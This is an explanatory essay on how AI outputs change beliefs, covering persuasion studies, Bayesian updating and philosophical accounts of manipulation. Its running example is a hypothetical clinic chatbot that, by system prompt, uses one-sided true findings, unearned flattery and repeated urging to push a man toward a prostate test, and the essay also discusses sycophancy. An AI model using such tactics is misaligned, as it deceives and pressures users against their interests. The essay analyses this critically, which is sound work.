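# How manipulative and biased AI outputs shape what people believe

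## What an epistemic harm is and how an AI output becomes a belief

Hundreds of millions of people ask AI chatbots questions every week, and the answers change what some of them believe. An epistemic harm is damage to what people believe or know, to their capacity to form beliefs well, or to their standing as sources of knowledge. AI systems can cause this harm by arguing for a false view, by giving a slanted picture made of true statements, or by agreeing with whatever the user already thinks. They can also correct mistakes. Experimenters can measure how far an AI output moves a belief, but judging whether the change left the person worse off also requires an account of what makes a belief a good one to hold.

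### The path of one claim

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether their town's cycle lane has slowed ambulances, and the chatbot answers yes.

That answer came from a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers fitted its internal numbers, or parameters, to an enormous body of writing. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this process also stores a great deal of information about the world. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such a model distinguishes continuations by how likely they are, not by whether they are true. This is a fair description of text prediction, but true sentences are often the likely ones. Marchal and colleagues side with philosophers who hold that a system can give justified outputs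 without grasping truth, as long as the outputs reliably track it.

Prediction is only part of what shaped the answer. Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. If the raters preferred confident or agreeable answers to correct ones, the model will tend to produce those instead. The company deploying the model can also set the answer's tone or its conclusion through the system prompt, a block of instructions placed ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. With web retrieval, software searches the internet and puts passages from the results into the model's input, so the answer about ambulances may come from one angry column in the local paper.

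The resident was looking for an answer, but other people come across AI text without asking for it. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of published US news articles were written wholly or partly by AI. A neighbour could read the ambulance claim without knowing that a model produced it.

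Next, someone has to believe it. Belief comes in degrees, and a credence is how confident a person is in a claim, from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the credence a person should reach after new evidence. In the odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, new odds equal old odds times the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

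H is the claim and E the evidence. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. (The word is an unfortunate one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* remarks: a "likelihood" here is the probability of the evidence given the claim, and not the other way round.)

The resident might start with odds of 1 to 4 that the lane has slowed ambulances, a credence of 0.2. With the numbers from a medical test in *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the chatbot would answer yes 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio of a yes is then 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the credence should rise to 3/7, or about 0.43. If the chatbot instead responds to the worry in the question and would answer yes 90% of the time whether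 or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.2, however fluent the answer.

People can't see the likelihood ratio of an AI output directly, but one study suggests they can learn from experience how far to rely on a model if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 hard two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model. The model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the fifth tested how far participants relied on it. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a model that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without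 that feedback, they went along with the model that had always been wrong 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38% of the time, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference.

The questions were deliberately hard. A separate group of students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the model against. The result may not carry over to subjects people know well. But people mostly ask chatbots for information or practical guidance, presumably often because they do not know the answer.

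The resident then repeats the claim at a council meeting without mentioning the chatbot, and a local news site reports the remark. When another resident asks the chatbot the same question a month later, it finds the report through web retrieval and again answers yes, now citing the report as a source. Nobody has checked the ambulance records, but the second answer looks like independent confirmation to anyone who has heard both. Someone who treats it that way multiplies the odds by 3 twice, which takes them from 1:4 to 9:4 and the credence to 0.69.

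### How studies report a change of belief

Jones and colleagues counted how often people switched to the model's side, but many persuasion experiments instead report how far ratings shift on a scale. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, had them talk by text with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then asked again. Ratings can change between the two askings for reasons unrelated to the persuader, so a control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute the remaining gap between their final ratings to the persuasion. They express that gap in percentage points, meaning points on the 0 to 100 scale.

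Members of the public acting as persuaders moved ratings by 4.7 points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 6.1), and AI systems moved them 8.2 points more (6.7 to 9.7). If researchers reran the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues coached elite debaters on the AI that had beaten them, the debaters' persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, but the interval (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero, so the coaching may have had no effect.

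Some studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. The students who tried out the questions for Jones and colleagues were 64.3% confident in their answers on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7. With that spread, a five-point shift is 5/25.7, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Using standard deviations lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but it also makes the same five-point shift look larger in a group whose members mostly agreed to begin with.

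An average shift of five points could mean that everyone moved by five or that one person in ten moved by fifty, and the second would worry most people more. Agreement with a policy is also not quite the same as a credence, because "the government should do this" mixes beliefs about facts with values. The size of a shift also doesn't show whether people ended up better informed, since a shift of eight points towards the truth, for good reasons, is a benefit.

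### When a changed belief is a harm

The plainest epistemic harm is a worse set of beliefs. The resident now believes, falsely, that the lane delays ambulances. This can happen without any false statements. Levy and Harris (2024), in *Truthful Misinformation*, describe reports of real events that are likely to leave people with false beliefs. Someone who reads an accurate account of every plane crash but nothing about the flights that land safely may conclude that driving is safer. *Misinformation and Epistemic Harm* (2023) goes further and counts any information that tends to lower the overall quality of a person's epistemic position. This includes information that makes people less confident of something they had good reason to believe.

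A person's capacity to form beliefs can also weaken while their beliefs stay accurate. A student who has an assistant summarise every reading may lose the ability to judge an argument unaided, even if the summaries are excellent. The evidence that AI has this effect is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study by Gerlich that found a negative association between frequent use of AI tools and critical thinking, but the same association would appear if weaker critical thinkers used the tools more often. People can also lose confidence in their own judgement. Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI*, argues that people surrounded by convincing fakes come to doubt both other people and their own ability to tell true from false.

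The remaining kind of harm concerns how others treat what a person knows. *Epistemic Injustice* (Demirtas, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses a woman's postpartum depression as mere "baby blues". Her beliefs are correct and her reasoning is sound, but the doctor does not take her word seriously. Philosophers call this epistemic injustice. Strictly speaking, it is a wrong, and *Carving at the Joints* (Dunne and Kotsonis, 2024) insists on distinguishing wrongs, which breach a duty owed to someone, from harms, which leave someone worse off. A restaurant that outcompetes its neighbour harms the neighbour's owner without wronging them, while a trespasser who damages nothing wrongs the landowner without harming them. The distinction is useful for AI because a carefully built assistant that passes on an error every expert shared makes its user's beliefs worse, arguably without anybody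 having wronged the user.

### True beliefs, badly acquired

If the lane really has slowed the ambulances, the resident who took the chatbot's word for it now has a true belief, and it may seem that nothing has gone wrong.

Plato raised this puzzle with the example of the road to Larissa, where a traveller with a true opinion about the way gets there just as well as one who knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* recounts his answer, that knowledge has a tether to the truth that mere opinion lacks. A traveller with only an opinion may lose confidence and turn back if the road at first seems to lead in the wrong direction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* likens a true belief without good support to a lucky guess. If the chatbot would have answered yes whatever the ambulances were doing, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.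 The resident's belief is then true only because the resident happened to ask about something true, and the next confident answer could change the resident's mind.

It can still be reasonable to take an AI system's word for things. Nobody can master every subject, and people already depend on scientists and journalists for much of what they know. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses "belief offloading" to mean letting an AI system do the work of forming and upholding one's beliefs. It counts endorsing a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it as one form of this, and accepts that some offloading is benign. Philosophers disagree about when reliance becomes a problem. Some think it is enough for the source to be reliable. Others think the believer should understand the grounds for the claim or, failing that, have checked that the source deserves trust. Someone who uses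 a very accurate assistant without ever asking why it should be accurate meets the first standard but not the second.

The stricter philosophers want to protect something close to epistemic agency, a person's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, develops the idea through a woman named Claire, who grew up in a racist environment, believes that white people are superior, and then learns that science does not support this. She wants to drop the belief. But propagandists use AI to target her with racist messages, her social media feed shows her people who share the old view, and AI tools keep offering her statistics that link skin colour to success and leave out the causes. Claire is still free in principle to change her mind, but revising the belief now takes more work than keeping it.

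The account is attractive because it requires only that revising a belief can get harder or easier, not that people have complete control over their beliefs, which many philosophers doubt anyone has. Its weakness is that Coeckelbergh argues from a thought experiment and doesn't measure how much harder AI makes revision. Families, churches and newspapers also make it harder for people to change their minds, and Claire became racist without the influence of a computer.

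### Three mechanisms, and a possible benefit

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three main mechanisms by which AI could make whole societies worse at forming accurate beliefs.

Persuasion is changing someone's mind through communication, by whatever means. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by making a person respond worse to reasons, though philosophers dispute the definition. Yang and colleagues group the two into one category, which includes both deliberate misuse, such as political manipulation, and unintended harm, such as sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

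Another is cognitive offloading, the use of outside tools to reduce mental work. People have long done this with notebooks and calculators, but Yang and colleagues say that AI makes a qualitatively different kind possible. One reason to agree is that a chatbot can take over more kinds of work than a calculator can, including planning, summarising and weighing arguments.

Another mechanism is the feedback loop, in which AI outputs shape what people write and believe, which in turn shapes later outputs. The ambulance claim that came back with a source attached is a small example. Yang and colleagues conclude that such loops already make people's beliefs, arguments or wording more alike (homogenisation) and may also lead to fragmentation. They expect the mechanisms to strengthen one another, which seems plausible because a person who has stopped checking answers is easier to persuade and passes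 on more of what they read.

They also think that AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though they do not expect this to happen by default. Much may depend on how the AI is designed. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) contrasts an AI that gives students finished answers, which can weaken their epistemic agency, with one that questions them and asks for justification, which can strengthen it. A differently designed AI might have given the resident who asked about the cycle lane the ambulance service's response times from before and after the lane opened, and warned that two months of figures are weak evidence.

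## How philosophers separate manipulation from persuasion

Rational persuasion works by giving a person honest reasons that they can inspect and reject. An AI system uses it when it changes a resident's mind by presenting the ambulance service's response times with a fair warning about how little they prove. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes coercion, the opposite extreme, as constraining someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. Manipulation lies somewhere between the two, but so do kinds of influence that hardly anyone would call manipulation, such as wearing a good suit to a job interview. Philosophers have been trying to define the difference for nearly fifty years.

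Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised 2026) separates the question of what counts as manipulation from the question of whether and why it is wrong, but an answer to one limits the answers to the other. For example, someone who defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and thinks manipulation is never permissible, has to forbid wearing a suit to make a good impression.

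Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood objects to this definition because a moral argument should point to facts that justify condemning something. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) gives an example. People explain what is wrong with social media by saying that it is manipulative, and this would explain almost nothing if "manipulative" already meant "wrong". People also sometimes admire manipulation, as in Wood's example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful handling instead of calling security.

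### Four conversations about a blood test

Suppose that Leonard, who is 60 and has no symptoms, asks a chatbot whether he should have a blood test for prostate cancer. Sensible people differ about this. Testing leads to earlier treatment, which saves some lives, but it also finds many cancers that would never have caused trouble, and treatment can leave men incontinent or impotent. A private clinic that sells the test runs the chatbot, and has written its system prompt to get men to book. (The clinic is in the story because most accounts of manipulation require someone with intentions, and a chatbot may have none.)

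The chatbot could go about it in any of these ways:

- It gives Leonard five true findings about the benefits of testing and leaves out five about the harms.
- It tells him that he has plainly thought about this more carefully than most patients, and then advises him to book.
- It gives the correct risk of dying from prostate cancer and describes, accurately and in detail, what the last months are like.
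- He says no, and it brings the test up again at the end of each of its next six answers.

Except where it leaves out the harms, suppose that it has told him both sides fairly.

### Bypassed reason and hidden influence

One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people do without any input from their deliberation. Subliminal advertising fits this well, at least in the popular version, where a message to drink Coke flashes past too quickly to notice and the viewer then buys one. (The real effects are probably far weaker.) But taken literally, the definition excludes almost everything people ordinarily call manipulation. Someone who is being guilt-tripped may deliberate a great deal about what to do. The clinic's tactics wouldn't count either, because Leonard thinks before he books.

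A looser version counts as manipulation any influence that works other than by giving reasons. That includes flattery and urging, but also a suit worn to a job interview, graphic pictures of what texting at the wheel can do, and moral appeals that ask people to imagine themselves in someone else's place. A defender could reply that feelings are often reasonable responses, as fear of a real danger is, but would then have to say which appeals to feeling are reasonable. That is close to the original question of what separates manipulation from persuasion. Cohen (2025) argues in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are often two aspects of the same thing. For instance, a doctor's calm manner may be what lets a frightened patient follow the argument.

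Neither version covers the one-sided facts, because each of the five findings is a reason and Leonard may think about them as carefully as anyone could.

Susser and colleagues emphasize secrecy. They define manipulation as intentionally exploiting a weakness in how a person makes decisions, in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their example is a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach only people suspected of having depression, and only at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. They do not have this worry about a doctor whose contact details appear on a health website. On their definition, people who later discover the trick feel played because they did not understand their own motives when they acted.

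Nagging is a problem for this account. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim, yet the parent may give in. Guilt trips can be just as open. Jongepier and Klenk cite Anne Barnhill's observation that people can be fully aware that someone is trying to make them feel guilty, feel guilty anyway, and act on it.

Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once people know what someone is doing to them, they can take it into account like any other influence, so strictly speaking the manipulation has not succeeded. This may be true of some guilt trips, but nagging works only if the parent notices it. Another reply reclassifies open pressure as mild coercion, which is also awkward because the teenager has not taken away any of the parent's options.

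On the hidden-influence account, then, neither the warning nor the urging manipulates Leonard, since he can see what the chatbot is doing. The flattery manipulates him only if he doesn't notice it. The one-sided facts are harder to classify, because Leonard could look up the harms of testing in a minute, but he would first have to suspect that something was missing.

### Trickery and pressure

Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, convinces Othello that his faithful wife has betrayed him, and Othello kills her. Almost any theory has to count what Iago does as manipulation. The example suggests that manipulation is related to deception but broader, since deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief, while manipulation can cause any kind of faulty state of mind.

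Noggle defended a version of this in 1996. He argued that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on things that matter less to the choice than others. Barnhill's 2014 version adds that the person falls short in ways that are typically not in their own interest. Claudia Mills (1995) put the idea in terms of reasons, writing that a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good".

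Noggle's remark about attention applies to the one-sided facts. The individual facts Leonard believes about the test may all be true, but he is thinking only about its benefits and probably ends up with a false belief about how they compare with its drawbacks. The flattery is a trick if the praise is unearned, particularly if it makes him trust the advice more than he should. The warning is acceptable as long as his fear is in proportion to the risk. If the description of somebody's last months makes a small risk seem likely, his fear is faulty, even though the chatbot gave him the right number.

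Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standards decide what is faulty. Suppose the clinic's doctors sincerely believe that every man of 60 should have the test, and leave out the harms because they think them exaggerated. On Mills's definition this is not manipulation, since the doctors do not think they are giving Leonard bad reasons. Others, including Jason Hanna, apply the standard of whether the state of mind really is faulty. That seems to fit Leonard's case better, since he is equally misinformed whatever the doctors believe, but somebody then has to judge which beliefs and feelings are mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Skwire's complaint that a book on manipulative marketing was too quick to label poorer people's choices as the result of manipulation when its authors considered those choices foolish. Anyone who judges a chatbot by whether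 its users reach the "right" decision could make the same error.

The trickery account has a more basic difficulty explaining manipulation that works through pressure. If someone threatens to end a friendship unless a friend lends them money, the threat gives the friend a good reason to lend it. The friend who does so may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. People still call this emotional blackmail, and most would say it was manipulative.

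In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King based their account of manipulation on this kind of pressure. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but agrees because he or she feels intimidated and hopes for a better relationship with the doctor. The pressure does not make refusal overwhelmingly difficult, as coercion would. If rational persuasion exerts no pressure and coercion exerts the most, manipulation covers the range between them.

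Of the clinic's four tactics, only the urging clearly counts as pressure. Iago is an obvious counterexample to the view that all manipulation is pressure, because he can ruin Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one way to manipulate. Even this may be too broad, because some pressure does not seem manipulative. In the encyclopedia's example, a person keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has made it clear that they are unwelcome, which is overbearing but does not seem manipulative. The same would be true of the chatbot if it brought Leonard a relevant new study each time it returned to the subject. If it only repeats itself, it gives him nothing new to think about and can succeed only by wearing him down.

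A simple fix is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed something like this in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and several philosophers have followed him. This definition covers most of the standard examples, but it doesn't explain why one word should apply to two such different things.

### What trickery and pressure might share

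Moti Gorin argues that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and that it need not bypass or damage anyone's rationality. He describes a politician who discovers that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office without caring about the environment herself. The voters have accepted good arguments for a true conclusion. If she has still manipulated them, it is probably because she chose the arguments for their effect and would have used bad ones if those had worked better.

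Not everyone will share that intuition. A barrister also chooses arguments because they will win, and few jurors who learned this would call it manipulation.

Massimo Renzo (2025) defines manipulation more strictly, as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The politician's voters do not obviously fail in either way. But suppose the test is right for Leonard, because his father and brother both had the disease. If he books it because the chatbot praised his judgement, he has done the right thing for a reason unrelated to his health, much as someone can arrive at a true belief by a lucky guess. The clinic has then manipulated him into a good decision.

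Both definitions are weak because the word "reasons" is ambiguous. It could mean all the reasons there are or only the ones Leonard can see, and it could cover only his own interests or also what he owes his family. Two people can therefore apply the same definition to the same conversation and disagree. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) instead places the fault in the influencer's carelessness, which matters for systems that have no intentions.

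In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle offers a simpler common element. On his Mistake Account, manipulation is influence that works by introducing a mistake. Trickery puts the mistake into someone's beliefs, feelings or attention. He argues that pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. The exhausted parent thinks buying the phone is the wrong decision but buys it anyway.

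This neatly covers both Iago and the teenager. But a parent who values a quiet month above the price of a phone may make no mistake by giving in, and the nagging seems just as manipulative. In the encyclopedia, Noggle himself leaves open whether the claim about akrasia will convince people. The claim also has an odd result for Leonard. The chatbot's urging has manipulated him if he still thinks the blood test is a bad idea when he books it, but not if he decides the test is worth having in order to be left alone, even though the chatbot behaves the same way in both cases.

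Cohen, in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), gives up on definitions. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning one that depends on a set of criteria, none of which is necessary. Cohen lists ten:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- how intense that intention is
- whether the influence gets into the target's head
- whether it exploits a psychological vulnerability
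- whether it bypasses or subverts rational control
- whether it lacks transparency
- its effect on the target
- whether the influencer acts for their own sake
- whether it makes the target a pawn in a larger plan
- how little influence people would normally expect in that setting

The more of these a case has, the closer it is to a standard example, and there is no sharp line where manipulation begins.

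If Cohen is right, that would explain why every definition has met a counterexample. But it would also make the concept less useful for settling arguments, because two people who agree about everything the clinic's chatbot did may still disagree about whether it was enough to count as manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk also point out that if no feature is common to all manipulation, no single moral reason can count against all of it.

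### Where the accounts disagree

Applied to Leonard's conversations, the definitions give roughly these verdicts, though the philosophers themselves might dispute some of them.

| Account | One-sided facts | Flattery | Vivid, accurate warning | Urging after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing deliberation entirely | No | No | No | No |
| Any influence other than giving reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
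| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if he could not easily notice the gap | Yes, if he does not notice it | No | No |
| Trickery (Noggle 1996, Barnhill, Mills) | Yes, though for Mills only if the clinic knows better | Yes, if the praise is unearned | Only if his fear outruns the risk | No |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin, Renzo) | Yes, if the clinic picked them only for their effect | Yes | Depends on why the clinic used it | Yes, if it adds no new reasons |
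| Mistake Account (Noggle 2025) | Yes, if they mislead him about the balance | Yes, if it makes him trust too much | Only if his fear outruns the risk | Yes, if he acts against his own judgement |
| Cluster concept (Cohen) | Fairly manipulative, more so from a supposed adviser | Fairly manipulative | Slightly, if at all | Fairly manipulative |

The warning is outright manipulation only if every non-rational influence counts as manipulation, and by that definition the suit is manipulative too. Philosophers disagree more about the urging, because it may leave Leonard's view of the test entirely accurate. Those who think manipulation always damages someone's thinking must either say the urging isn't manipulative or find a hidden mistake, as Noggle does. Those who define manipulation by how one person treats another can call the urging manipulative without finding a mistake.

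The one-sided facts are the hardest case, because there is nothing wrong with any single statement the chatbot made to Leonard. Some versions are easy to judge. In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein describes a seller who stresses to a naive buyer that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. The seller has deceived the buyer without making a false statement. The clinic has done the same if it wants Leonard to believe that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and knows that this is doubtful. But someone who is sincere can also mislead by selecting facts.

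Bayes' rule shows where the error comes in. Suppose that Leonard starts with even odds that the test is worth having, that each favourable finding has a likelihood ratio of 2 and each unfavourable one a ratio of 1/2, and that the findings are independent. All ten together would leave him where he began:

$$2^5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 1$$

The five findings Leonard hears multiply his odds by 32, raising his credence from 0.5 to about 0.97. He judges each finding correctly, but he wrongly assumes the chatbot would have told him about unfavourable ones too. Had he known how it chose them, he would have asked how many findings there were in all. A definition of manipulation that applies to each reason separately will miss this error, because the error is in what he believes about his source.

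The chatbot cannot tell Leonard everything, but it does not follow that it may choose what to tell him based on what will make him book. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open, sometimes argue that choosing a framing deliberately is not manipulative, since some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

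It is less clear how the chatbot should choose which facts to include. Giving equal numbers of points on each side would be a poor rule, since the evidence on many questions is lopsided and a false balance would mislead people too. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. One way to apply the idea of disclosure here is to ask whether Leonard would still find the answer convincing if the chatbot told him how it had picked the facts. It probably wouldn't bother him to learn that the chatbot left out the side effects because he had asked only about survival, but it would bother him to learn that it left out everything that might have put him off.

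Expectations also matter, as Cohen's tenth criterion implies. If Leonard read the same five findings in the clinic's brochure, he would know that the clinic wanted his money and would discount them, but he may not think of a chatbot as a salesman. This matters in practice because experiments suggest that conversational AI persuades best when it fills its answers with factual claims.

### How wrong, and when

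Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong, a position that resembles Kant's view that lying is wrong whatever the consequences. Suppose an interrogator can find a bomb only by manipulating the captured terrorist who hid it. If manipulation is always wrong, the interrogator must let the bomb go off.

On a milder view, manipulation is always wrong to some extent, but other considerations can outweigh that wrong. Philosophers call such a wrong *pro tanto*. On this view, the interrogator is right to manipulate the terrorist, but only because no better method is available. If an honest appeal would have worked equally well, the interrogator should have used it.

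On the remaining view, manipulation is only presumptively (*prima facie*) wrong. Circumstances can cancel the presumption, and then nothing counts against the manipulation. In that case, the interrogator would have no moral reason to prefer the honest appeal.

Whether manipulation is always wrong to some extent or only presumed wrong would affect how people design a chatbot. Suppose a man with crushing chest pain refuses to call an ambulance because he does not want to make a fuss, and the chatbot keeps urging him until he calls. Nearly everyone would approve. But if the urging is manipulation, and manipulation is always wrong to some extent, the designers still have a reason to look for an equally effective approach that doesn't wear him down. They have no such reason if the danger he is in cancels the presumption that manipulation is wrong.

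Marcia Baron combines the two milder views. In her view, bluffing in a game or playing on an audience's emotions in a drama is not wrong at all, so it is acceptable for a chatbot to misdirect an opponent in poker. In other cases manipulation is wrong, but other considerations can outweigh the wrong. This position seems the most plausible, since it fits both the poker game and the feeling that the interrogator should have tried honesty first.

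Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He thinks it seems bad because people think of extreme examples, and he also counts as manipulation things like using non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes better. In the chapter *On Manipulation in Politics*, he argues that democracies need some manipulation to get people to take part and to overcome their reluctance to listen. The dispute is partly about definitions, because the more harmless behaviour a definition includes, the less reason there is to presume that manipulation is wrong. But even someone who accepts Cohen's broad usage has to explain what is wrong with the bad cases.

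### Harm, autonomy and the helpful manipulator

Harm is the most obvious reason manipulation is wrong, but it doesn't seem to be the only one. Iago destroys Othello, and the clinic may send Leonard into treatment that he did not need. But if the test catches a dangerous cancer early, Leonard is better off, and many would still say that the clinic should not have flattered him into taking it. If harm were the only reason, well-meant manipulation that succeeded could never be even slightly wrong.

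The most modest reply from defenders of the harm explanation is that harm makes manipulation worse but isn't the only thing wrong with it. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives a welfare-based argument alongside a Kantian one. Manipulators displace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake, and if those people usually know their own interests best, manipulation will tend to leave them worse off, even though it sometimes helps. The welfare argument supports a general rule against manipulation better than it explains what is wrong when the manipulator does know best.

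Susser and colleagues go further and say that even purely kind manipulation does harm, because the fundamental harm is to the process of deciding rather than its outcome. They ask the reader to imagine that a bad habit someone has fought all their life disappears overnight. The person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. They do not conclude that manipulation is always wrong, since the good might outweigh the harm if it were the only way to save someone's life. Their reply is a good one, but the harm it describes is a loss of autonomy, which is a different subject.

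Autonomy, in their account, is the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. It requires that people can think a choice through and could, on reflection, endorse their reasons as their own. Hidden influence can lead people towards ends they have not chosen, and can make them act for reasons they would not recognise. This can explain what is wrong with flattering Leonard into a test that turns out to help him, because he acted on a reason he would probably disown.

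Helpful manipulators are also a problem for the autonomy explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Suppose a woman has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend seems to have supported her autonomous decision, yet an honest way of doing so would still have been better, and the autonomy explanation does not obviously account for this. Some defenders of the explanation may simply deny that the friend did anything wrong. A more plausible reply is that the friend briefly undermined the woman's autonomy to protect it in the long run. On this view, honesty would have been better because it would have avoided the brief loss of autonomy, but the overall gain justified the friend's action. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks it wrong to override a person's autonomy even to protect it.

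Sarah Buss (2005) disputes the basic premise of the explanation. She argues that manipulators usually leave people to make their own choices, and rely on them to do so. She also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. Her opponents can answer that false beliefs make people worse at achieving their chosen ends, which is a loss of autonomy of some kind. They can also answer that the manipulation people welcome in courtship is not wrongful. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, accept part of Buss's conclusion, namely that someone can manipulate a person who remains fully autonomous. They say researchers have to test whether a particular technology reduces its users' autonomy.

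Renzo argues that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator uses someone's capacity to reason for the manipulator's own ends, rather than switching it off. He applies this even to kind manipulators who want only what their target wants, because they have imposed that end instead of leaving the person free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, rejects the claim that manipulation necessarily shows disrespect. His example of an insecure guest is a fair one, because people who help a nervous visitor relax do not usually seem to be using the visitor for anything.

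Sophie Gibert (2023) doubts that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. She argues that when it is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, and that philosophers should look for that right. Her account works well for the one-sided facts. Leonard asked for advice, the clinic let him think he was getting it, and people who offer advice plausibly owe some honesty about what they leave out. It is harder to name the right that a chatbot infringes by flattering him or by mentioning the test for the sixth time.

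## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate, and how manipulation is measured

The clinic in Leonard's story wanted bookings and wrote instructions to get them, so somebody intended to influence him. Suppose instead that he asks a general-purpose chatbot about the blood test. Nobody has told it to sell anything, but it still praises his judgement and leaves out the harms of testing. Leonard ends up with the same lopsided view as before. There is a simple argument that the chatbot has not manipulated him:

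1. Manipulating someone requires an intention to influence them.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. So AI systems cannot manipulate anyone.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. Even if the conclusion is true, the clinic can still manipulate Leonard through a chatbot, just as a forger can commit forgery with a pen. The conclusion therefore matters only in cases where no person aimed to manipulate.

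### Testing the premises

The best reason to believe the first premise is that it keeps accidental influence from counting as manipulation. A very tall man may intimidate people just by standing near them, but we wouldn't call that manipulation.

It is less clear what the manipulator has to intend. Susser and colleagues require an intention to exploit a weakness. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to intend some aim and be reckless about how one achieves it. Baron's view seems right about people. A man can manipulate his sister into lending him money by making her feel guilty, while sincerely believing that he is only explaining how bad things are.

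Even Baron's version has trouble with automated selection. Imagine a shopkeeper whose software shows visitors different versions of a checkout page and keeps whichever sells the most. The winning page has a countdown timer that restarts whenever someone reloads the page. The software kept this version because the timer fooled people into hurrying, but nobody put the timer there for that reason, and the shopkeeper has never seen it. Baron could call the shopkeeper reckless, but she could say that the software manipulates people only if software can have aims, which the second premise denies.

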